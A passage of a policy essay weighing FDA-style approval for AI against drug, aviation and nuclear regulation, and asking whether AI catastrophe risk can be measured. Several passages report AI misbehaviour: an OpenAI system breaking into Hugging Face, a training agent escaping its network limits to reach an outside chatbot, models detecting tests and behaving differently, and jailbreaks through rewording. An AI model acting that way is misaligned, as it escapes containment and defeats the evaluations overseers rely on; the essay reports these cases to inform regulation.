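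Howard prefers rules for high-risk uses. In a statement that Willison (2024) quoted, he named healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Each has an identifiable operator who could apply for approval, and a similar rule for finance would cover the insurer. But criminals wouldn't apply, so this approach leaves misuse to the police and to defences such as email scanners.

The FDA's experience also shows how much regulators can miss when they sort products by use. The FDA puts the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose faulty software killed several patients in the 1980s, in the same category as a clamp that holds a patient's head still. Kim also notes that an AI device can often do more than its maker intended, and that doctors may use it for purposes nobody has tested.

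Some advocates of regulation would argue that if a developer can't say what its product is for or how it might fail, the regulator should demand more evidence. Kim takes this view of medical AI and would treat any device that depends mainly on a machine-learned model as higher risk by default. The FDA has put only 16 of the 1,247 AI devices in its highest risk class. The argument for demanding more evidence resembles Russell's reply to the bird breeders, and it rebuts the view that a product without a definition should escape regulation.

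Taken literally, a requirement to list every use of a product before selling it would have kept computers off the market, since nobody in 1950 could have listed everything people would do with them. Advocates need a reason to treat AI models differently, and the best one is that some models can now act without step-by-step instructions. An ordinary computer breaks into another company's systems only if somebody writes or runs a program to do it. This reason applies much more strongly to agents with access to tools and networks than to a chatbot that only produces text. A regulator that accepted it would base its requirements more on what a system can do by itself than on how many uses people might find for it.

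## The objection that approval comes too early and costs too much

Critics who think approval is premature or too expensive would still object even if the product had a workable definition. Some say nobody can write sensible safety rules for machines that don't exist yet. Others say that holding useful systems back also causes deaths, though less visibly than an accident does.

### Turbojets in 1930

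Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but doesn't share their fears. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared worrying about human-level AI to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" He said that nobody had built a turbojet then, and that turbojets later became extremely reliable. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) also quotes him as saying that if developers realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

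LeCun used the comparison to explain why people find it hard to imagine safe AI, but he later applied it to regulation. According to Gizmodo, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI at that stage would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

The strongest form of the argument is that regulators know too little about a new technology early on to write good rules for it. Britain's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in flight in 1954 because repeated pressurisation had cracked the cabin. Engineers had badly underestimated that danger even though they had the finished aircraft to examine. A committee writing jet safety rules in 1930 would have known only propeller aircraft, and it might have prohibited good designs without preventing the cracks.

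But the US government had been certifying aircraft since 1927, before there were jets, and Britain also had a certification system when the Comet arrived. After the second crash the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate, and investigators found the cause. So the history of the turbojet is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules for a machine that hasn't been invented, but a poor reason to delay setting up a regulator.

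LeCun accepts some regulation of how AI is deployed, but in January 2026 he told a British parliamentary group that governments should not regulate research and development, because doing so hands control of the rules to big technology companies. According to the CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026), he did want rules wherever deploying AI may greatly affect people's rights, a position close to Howard's. He also said that today's AI agents can't predict the consequences of their actions, and called this "a very bad way of designing systems". When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models in June, he responded "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

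His 2023 argument looks weaker now because it places the danger in a future invention, while the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 already existed. Whether or not that system counts as human-level, OpenAI learned how it would behave by running it. "You just don't build it" helps only if the developer can recognise the danger before building the system.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem decades ago. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee why they should, and by the time they can see why, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) uses this dilemma to argue for early but adaptable rules. LeCun stresses how hard it is to foresee problems early, while Russell stresses how hard it is to fix them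 late. "We can't afford to take 30 or 40 years, we can't afford mistakes," Russell said in September 2023, according to Fortune (2023).

### Benefits that nobody counts

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American technology policy analysts, argued that requiring approval for AI would be too burdensome in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* in June 2023. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, they wrote, so many audits would be obsolete before anyone finished them. They also argued that each approval would give opponents of AI another chance to block it, and that the leading companies would help design the rules and then benefit when those rules raised their rivals' costs.

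By 2026 critics relied mainly on the FDA's own record. In May a White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, said that the Trump administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", like a drug. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded by citing the history of beta blockers, which treat heart disease and high blood pressure. According to the essay, the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that such delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year.

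The essay blames the agency's incentives. Officials who approve a harmful drug face angry patients and congressional hearings, but hardly anyone traces a death to a drug that arrived too late. The essay calls the deaths caused by such delays an "invisible graveyard". Delaying a general-purpose model could cause more deaths than delaying a drug, since the same model might help to read scans, find new drugs and repair insecure software.

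The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts. The comparison is a little unfair, because drug development starts with the discovery of the compound and includes years of research that no regulator requires. But the FDA's review alone takes 6 to 10 months, which would be 40% to 100% of a model's lifespan.

People wouldn't necessarily lose the same share of the benefits. If every model waited six months for approval while its developer worked on the next one, the public would always be using models about six months behind the best ones developed. The loss would be the value of those six months of progress. It could be much larger if developers needed the income from one model to pay for the next, because each delay would then slow all the later models too.

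### What the 1962 drug law cost

Economists have studied the price of delay most closely in the case of the 1962 US drug law. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company could sell a new drug automatically unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. The 1962 law ended automatic approval, required evidence that the drug worked as well as evidence that it was safe, and gave the FDA control over human trials. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, give figures for what happened next:

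| Period | New drugs introduced in the US | Their share of drug sales at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, blamed the law for the whole decline. He counted an average of 43 drug introductions a year in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after it, according to Econlib. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was comparable to a 5–10% tax on all prescriptions, according to a summary by the university's Becker Friedman Institute.

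Peltzman's method could not separate the law's effects from those of other changes at about the same time. He estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand up to 1962, projected that relationship forward, and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. But companies may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Better toxicology had made testing more expensive, and the thalidomide disaster had frightened doctors and manufacturers, who might have become more careful without any new law.

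Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison because it had the same science and the same scare but didn't require proof of efficacy until 1971. Drug discoveries fell there too while research spending rose, which suggests that the American law was not the only cause of the American decline. But American regulation may have caused some of the British decline, because US companies sold many of their drugs in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, so their method would tend to understate the law's effect. They also found no sign that Britain's milder 1963 reform had done similar damage.

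The expert panels Peltzman consulted rated fewer than 10% of new drugs as ineffective both before and after the law. This is evidence against the argument by the FDA's defenders that the missing drugs were mostly useless.

The law probably did keep useful drugs off the market, though nobody has cleanly separated its share of the decline from that of other causes. The implications for AI are less clear. The most criticised part of the law was the demand for proof of efficacy, whereas researchers such as Russell and Bengio are asking for proof of safety. But they would also want the other two changes Congress made in 1962, an end to approval by default and control over early tests, and the studies can't show how much of the damage each change caused.

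Recent estimates of the cost of a new drug come close to the billion dollars that Hinton mentioned. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, studied 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The median direct cost was $150 million, or $708 million including the cost of capital and of failed drugs. The mean was higher, at $1.31 billion, because a few drugs were extremely expensive. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* puts the mean at $879 million, and an often-cited older estimate is $2.8 billion.

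Regulation isn't responsible for all of this spending. Companies would do some testing anyway, and much of the money goes on drugs that fail. Without the trials, companies might have sold some of those drugs to patients. The figures give some support to the claim that approval favours big companies. Mulcahy and colleagues found that smaller firms spent about 38% more than the top 20 for each month a patient was in a trial, although large firms often have lower unit costs even in unregulated markets.

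The largest estimate of the cost of delay comes from Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist. The Becker Friedman Institute reports his calculation that a half-year delay in approving COVID-19 vaccines cost the United States about a trillion dollars. Mulligan knew by then that the vaccines worked, which regulators in mid-2020 did not. Most counts of the invisible graveyard also rely on hindsight. They include the losses from good products that came late, but a full account would subtract the harm that rejected products would have caused if approved.

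### Medical AI on both sides of the Atlantic

Critics also point to AI that Europeans can use and Americans can't. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 approved AI products for analysing images of the eye. The EU had approved 35 of them, Australia 8 and the United States 3. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) covered 26 tissue-analysis products that companies could sell in Europe or Britain, only one of which had FDA approval.

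Two Boston physicians cite both reviews in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* as evidence that the FDA is holding back American medicine. They add that software from the company Harrison.ai can identify 124 findings on a chest X-ray abroad but has US authorisation for only five. (The authors disclose that they know the company through board service and joint research.)

These samples exaggerate the gap between Europe and the United States. The pathology review started from products on the European and British markets, so it couldn't have found one sold only in America. A later search, in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, found four FDA-authorised pathology products, still fewer than in Europe. Across all of medicine, the totals were nearly equal between 2015 and 2020. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular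 Imaging* counts 240 machine-learning devices approved in Europe in that period and 222 in the United States. Europe has since tightened its rules.

Americans are doing without dozens of products, but people outside the manufacturers often can't tell how much those products would have helped. In Europe, manufacturers had certified 24 of the 26 pathology products themselves. Only 11 had been tested in a peer-reviewed study on data from outside the original source. Of the 36 eye products, seven had no published evidence at all, and the 131 studies of the others included one randomised trial. The manufacturers may have given regulators better evidence in private, but European law didn't require them to publish it, whereas the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions.

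### Reactors and airliners

Nuclear power may be the critics' best example. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, which favours regulating AI, says regulators responded to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with overly strict rules. It cites an estimate that nuclear power causes about 600 times fewer deaths than oil per unit of electricity. If so, a rule that stops a reactor can lead to more deaths if a fossil fuel plant runs in its place.

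Chernobyl can't have caused the American decline, because US utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s. Regulation doesn't explain all of the cost either. In a 2020 paper in the journal Joule, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that supervision and other indirect expenses caused more than half of the rise in US construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some of the indirect expenses may also have come from regulation, for instance when builders had to redo work after a rule changed, so regulation's exact share of the increase is uncertain.

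The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and opened about seven years late. Most of the overrun came after the NRC licensed them in 2012. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and the licensing framework and proposed safety thresholds of 2026 are part of the same effort. Faster decisions would help companies with unproven designs, but Vogtle's overrun suggests that they won't make construction cheap.

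Aviation is the best example for the other side. According to Eguiluz and colleagues, a passenger in the United States or Canada in 1959 faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. In recent years the chance in the US and EU has been about 1 in 29 million. US airports now handle roughly 10 million scheduled flights a year, which would mean 400 fatal crashes a year at the 1959 rate, compared with about one every three years at the recent rate.

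Airlines carried about 300 million passengers worldwide in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Strict certification did not prevent that growth and probably contributed to it, since few people would fly if 400 airliners crashed every year. But better engines, radar and flight simulators also made flying safer, and nobody knows whether manufacturers would have built cheaper or more inventive aircraft under looser rules.

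### Laws that followed disasters

In all three industries, governments usually tightened the rules after something terrible had happened. Three Mile Island led to the NRC's safety goals, and the main American laws on drugs and aviation have similar origins:

| Disaster | Harm | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Required evidence of safety before sale, 1938 |
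| Collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, 1956 | 128 deaths | Created the agency that became the FAA, 1958 |
| Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, late 1950s and early 1960s | More than 10,000 babies with severe deformities | Required evidence of efficacy and controlled human trials, 1962 |

Thalidomide is one of the strongest examples in favor of requiring approval before sale. Very few of the children it harmed were American, because the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence and the drug never went on sale in the United States. The agency knew of 17 affected children in the country, some of whose mothers had taken samples that the company had given to doctors.

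The thalidomide case gives weaker support to the 1962 law. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has led to deaths ever since by discouraging new drugs. They are largely right about prevention. Kelsey was using powers the FDA had held since 1938, and the law's main new requirement was proof that drugs worked, whereas thalidomide's problem was safety. The law's controls on human trials were more relevant, because American patients had received thalidomide as trial samples.

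Kelsey's early doubts about the drug were mainly about nerve damage. The delay protected Americans from birth defects because the drug was already on sale in other countries, where people took the risk and the evidence emerged. Waiting for evidence from abroad could likewise reveal that an AI model gives bad medical advice but, like staged access, it offers little protection against a model that escapes.

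### Russell's Chernobyl

Russell thinks governments may not be able to wait for a disaster before legislating on AI. He has told a story about this since at least February 2026, when he told NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would make governments regulate. Russell repeated the phrase in a Guardian column in June. In Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he explains the executive's other scenario, in which governments do nothing until a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

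The story is second-hand and the executive is anonymous, so it is weak evidence of how likely either scenario is. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hinton also expects a Chernobyl-style AI disaster sooner or later. But waiting for a disaster, like learning from air crashes, only works if somebody survives. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that good industry standards can emerge from experience with released products, and accepts that this process is slower and messier than licensing. Learning from experience worked for the Comet airliner, but nothing guarantees that a survivable AI accident will come before an unsurvivable one.

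Russell also uses Chernobyl to appeal to the AI industry's self-interest. At a 2024 conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, he described the checks on aircraft and medicines and then said that Chernobyl "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry" (ITU, *AI Governance Day*). This exaggerates, since more than 400 reactors are still running. But the accident at one Soviet plant did turn voters in other countries against reactors of quite different designs. A careful AI company could likewise suffer from a careless rival's accident, so it has a reason to want rules that bind them both.

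People who worry about overregulation also have a reason to consider early rules. If Noema is right about reactors, and Hooper and Henderson about drugs, laws passed after a disaster tend to be too strict or to address the wrong problem. Moderate rules adopted in a calm period might burden innovators less than laws passed by frightened legislators. Critics can fairly reply that legislators write bad laws in calm periods too. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute opposes drug-style approval, but in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) he calls the informal American review of models potentially worse, because companies can't see its standards or appeal.

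### Weighing a delay against a catastrophe

Historical evidence can provide a rough estimate of the harm caused by delaying ordinary products. Deciding whether to accept that harm to avoid an irreversible loss also requires an estimate of how much the delay would reduce the risk.

Suppose that holding back a powerful model for six months cost the United States a trillion dollars, as much as Mulligan's vaccine delay. If saving a life is worth $10 million, close to the figures that US agencies use, the delay costs as much as 100,000 deaths. The country has about 340 million people. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by more than

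100,000 ÷ 340,000,000, or about 1 in 3,400.

Someone who thinks the model carries a 10% risk of such a catastrophe should accept the delay if it removes even 0.3% of that risk, while someone who puts the risk at one in a million should refuse even if the review would remove all of it. The records of the FDA and FAA can't show which estimate is right, because neither agency has ever regulated a product that could kill everyone.

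Like the extinction limit based on the NRC's 0.1% rule, the calculation leaves out any catastrophes that AI might prevent. A six-month delay would reduce the risk only if somebody used the time to find a fault, fix it or build a defence against it.

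## Can AI risk be measured well enough to set a limit?

A regulator needs to estimate the chance of catastrophe to judge whether a six-month delay is worthwhile or whether a model meets a numerical limit. It can estimate the rate of a common failure by running the system many times and counting the failures. The rarer the failure, the more runs this takes, and the number quickly becomes unmanageable.

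### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who has seen *n* uses and no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

3 ÷ *n*.

A hundred runs without a failure show only that the system fails less than 3% of the time. Aviation's standard for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion hours. To show that the system meets it, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years. A single failure during testing would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

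In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that statistical testing could not establish such low failure rates for software. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the answer most versions give. The failure probabilities can be multiplied together only if the versions fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program a million times each, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli added that nobody could confirm independence at the one-in-a-billion level without an equally infeasible amount of testing.

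In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that if someone with no prior opinion of a program sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Evidence of careful design can raise that chance, but they doubted that it could raise it enough for systems that must almost never fail.

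They recommended using software for jobs that need only a modest, testable level of reliability. The computers that shut down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency are an example. Their designers aimed for no more than about one failure in 10,000 emergencies, because a simpler system without software backed up the computers. Showing that they met this target would take about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

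### What a billion conversations can show

AI developers can collect far more data than aircraft manufacturers. If a particular harm never occurs in three billion chatbot conversations, its rate is probably below one per billion conversations. Data on this scale is very useful for measuring frequent harms such as bad medical advice, if somebody notices them.

Heavy use helps much less with measuring the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. More conversations give more evidence that each one is safe, but they also create more chances for one to go wrong, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and has to meet Russell's looser limit for extinction, 1 in 100 million per year. Each conversation could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 37 quintillion (a quintillion is a billion billion). Showing this would take about 110 quintillion conversations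 without a catastrophe, or 300 million years of use. A chatbot with only a thousand conversations a day would also need 300 million years.

A developer could avoid this by testing a model far more heavily than people will ever use it, but only if the tests resemble real use, which AI tests often don't.

AI risk is hard to measure partly because some users search for failures. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after small changes in wording or format that kept the meaning the same. If each rewording had a 10% chance of turning a refusal into an answer, someone who tried ten independent rewordings would succeed about 65% of the time. An average failure rate for ordinary users would reflect almost none of this risk.

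Conditions also change after the test. Customers connect a model to new tools, and attackers tell each other what works, so a sample of last month's conversations may not represent next month's.

The most awkward problem is that a model, unlike a mechanical part such as a pump, may recognise a test and behave differently. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut the diesel cars' emissions only during them, so regulators measured the wrong thing for years. A language model could learn something similar in training without anyone intending it. OpenAI tells staff in its training guidelines to track whether models notice that they are in a test and adjust, according to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If a model behaves differently in tests, a million clean trials may reveal very little about its behaviour outside the laboratory.

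Current models also fall far short of aviation's standard on easy tasks, where none of these difficulties arises. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. All five gave at least one correct answer in every group, so they mostly had the ability but used it unreliably.

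The models probably fail less often in ordinary use than these figures suggest, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Misreading a picture is also rarely dangerous. But the failure rates are still far above one in a billion, and the test is too small to show whether a system had reached that level. Even a perfect score on all 544 questions would show only that the failure rate on such questions was below about 0.55%.

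### Predicted and actual meltdowns

Nuclear history provides a rough test of whether probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of parts, gives the right answer.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's commercial reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one melted core. Five have melted, one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

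5 ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 4,000 reactor-years

That is five times the predicted rate. But a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so it may be fairer to count accidents:

3 ÷ 20,000 = about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years

This is three times the prediction, but luck could explain the difference. If the true expectation were one accident, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the study examined two American plants and did not cover Soviet designs. The United States has had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, where the study's estimate implies a quarter of one. But counting partial melts in early and experimental reactors would make the record worse.

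An error of a factor of three to five is a respectable result for an event that no large commercial reactor had experienced when the study appeared. It is far smaller than the disagreements about AI, where estimates of the same risk can differ by a factor of thousands. The study also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. Fukushima revealed a worse weakness, since accurate failure rates for pumps and generators don't help much if one wave disables them all. The plant's owner had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that arrived was about 14 metres high.

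Nobody can check the newest estimates in the same way, because showing that meltdowns happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years would take 300,000 reactor-years without one, or about 750 years with 400 reactors. Regulators therefore learn what they can from near misses. Since 1979 the NRC has estimated how close each serious incident came to core damage. When inspectors found in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, the NRC put the chance of core damage over the previous year at about 6 in 1,000.

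AI incidents could provide similar evidence. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in the network settings. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours later. With enough such cases, analysts could estimate how often containment fails and how long people take to react. They would still have little idea how often a model trying to avoid detection would succeed, because successful attempts wouldn't be in the data.

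### Harms that nobody has listed

Reactor analysts know which outcome they are trying to prevent. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that AI is a harder problem, because many of the possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them yet. This is deep uncertainty, in which analysts can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes or can't even list them.

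They contrast AI with drugs. A regulator may worry that a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and how it affects patients. Only its frequency is unknown, and a trial can measure that. Medicine took more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary and reporting systems needed to count such harms.

Even a familiar AI risk is hard to specify. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an exercise by the think tank RAND in which researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Using a language model made little difference to their plans. The exercise did not show whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier weapon or a quite different use for the model, and the models tested are now far out of date.

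An estimate of AI risk can be far too low if it omits one kind of disaster. In the simplest insurance model, the expected yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst includes only one kind of AI disaster, which happens once in 50 years and costs $10 billion. The expected loss is $200 million a year. If the analyst has missed another kind, which happens once in 1,000 years and costs $10 trillion, the true figure is $10.2 billion a year, about 50 times higher. The analyst would not discover the omission by collecting more precise data on the first kind.

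Carpenter and colleagues borrow their remedy from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from specified attacks that have never happened, including a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. For AI, one group would write equally detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat. The writers and underwriters should work independently, so that nobody estimates the probability of a scenario they wrote. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, since the details can show that a scenario requires several unlikely steps.

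The process would probably improve estimates of large but insurable losses, such as those from a cyberattack on several banks. I expect it would help less with estimates of extinction risk, even if the scenarios were good. Underwriters have a reason to be accurate because they lose money when they underprice a risk, but they would never have to pay claims after an extinction, so they lack that incentive when estimating its probability.

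Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method is available for extinction caused by AI, which leaves personal judgement expressed as a number. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much either, because saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% barely lowers someone's score in a normal forecasting contest.

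In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 0.38%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments but hardly changed their estimates.

An advocate of limits could reply that the gap doesn't affect the decision. Even 0.38%, spread over 78 years, is about 1 in 20,000 per year, or 5,000 times Russell's looser limit. This doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because they deny that either number is good evidence, and averaging two guesses doesn't produce a measurement. But their argument also applies to low estimates, so it doesn't support anyone who says the risk is below 1 in 100 million.

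### From a limit to something testable

A risk threshold may be useful even if nobody can measure the risk directly. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung suggest that companies state how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to work out which abilities would be too dangerous (capability thresholds), and then base most decisions on tests of those abilities. They consider risk thresholds more principled but capability thresholds easier to apply.

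An invented example shows how a risk limit might be translated into a capability threshold. Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts assume that ten people a year would seriously try to use it for such an attack and that its safeguards would stop nine of them. To stay within the limit, the model can raise the tenth person's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. Experts decide which test results would indicate an increase of that size, and those results become the capability threshold. If the safeguards stopped 99 attackers in 100, the model could raise an attacker's chance of success by ten times as much and still meet the limit.

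None of these inputs is easy to obtain, and the experts' last step is mostly judgement. The calculation is still better than a capability threshold alone, because an outsider can see which assumption matters most and dispute it.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, developed a more detailed version in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They start with a scenario, such as criminals using AI to extort money from companies, and break it down into quantities they can estimate. They first estimate what each quantity would be if no AI were used, then how a model with a given score on relevant tests would change it. They combine these estimates in a simulation, which gives a range of outcomes and their probabilities.

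Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 1% of attacks succeed and each success does $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If experts think a model would let each group attack 30 companies and raise the success rate to 1.5%, the expected damage rises to $45 million. A regulator could compare the extra $25 million with a limit.

Cybercrime suits this method because police and insurers have records of what happens without AI, whereas there is no such baseline for loss of control. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that the use of established risk methods on frontier AI was still comparatively limited, and that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models.

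The certification scheme in Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* separates the political decision from the technical one more clearly. A public authority sets the acceptable failure rate for a listed set of conditions, much as it sets a speed limit knowing that some people will still die. Testers only check whether the system meets that rate, and they test it again after a significant update.

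Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a camera system that makes a car brake for pedestrians, which may fail once in a billion hours. They divide this allowance among causes of failure, according to how often each condition occurs:

(share of time in condition 1 × failure rate in condition 1) + (share of time in condition 2 × failure rate in condition 2) + … ≤ 1 in a billion

A regulator could allow a higher failure rate in rarer conditions without exceeding its overall limit. Suppose electronic noise is always present, glare affects 1% of driving and a scratched lens affects 0.1%. The regulator could allow one failure per 2 billion hours from noise, one per 40 million hours of glare and one per 4 million hours with a scratched lens. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these rates add up to one failure per billion hours of driving.

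This is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl list certifying a real system as future work. Certification at this level would probably be extremely difficult. The method uses a bell curve to avoid billions of trials on each image, but testers must also generalise from the sampled images to all others. For this, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for how far a sample average can be from the true one. Reducing that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would require about 2.3 quintillion images. A better formula would need fewer, but without further assumptions about the images, any formula would need at least about 4.6 billion.

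At a limit of 1 in 100, the same formula requires about 23,000 images, which is feasible. The scheme therefore looks promising for common failures of narrow systems. It is of little use against catastrophic risk from general-purpose models, because it does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the conditions the authority has listed.

### What companies use instead of a number

Twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

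The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds at two levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, the company won't release it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be sufficient during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Company leaders judge what counts as sufficient.

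The Critical level came into use on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold had already influenced the company's behaviour. In August it had paused some of its newest model's training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, 日本時事新聞 reports. But OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework as Astra neared the threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, so the revision may well have made the rules stricter. Still, in nuclear power the regulator sets the limits, and a reactor operator can't revise them when a new design comes close.

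Testers can compare a new model with a baseline, as RAND's exercise did, to find out whether it makes an attack easier without estimating the absolute chance of one. But small increases in risk can compound. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point.

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. British nuclear operators have to write one, and Britain extended the approach to offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the run won't cause serious harm outside the company. Supporting claims might be that the model is unlikely to attempt anything dangerous, that its isolated environment would stop most attempts, and that staff would notice the rest in time. The developer gives evidence for each claim and states its assumptions.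 The argument can include probabilities where they exist, but it doesn't need one for every claim.

The method's weakness is that a company can write a persuasive case for something dangerous. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

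In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

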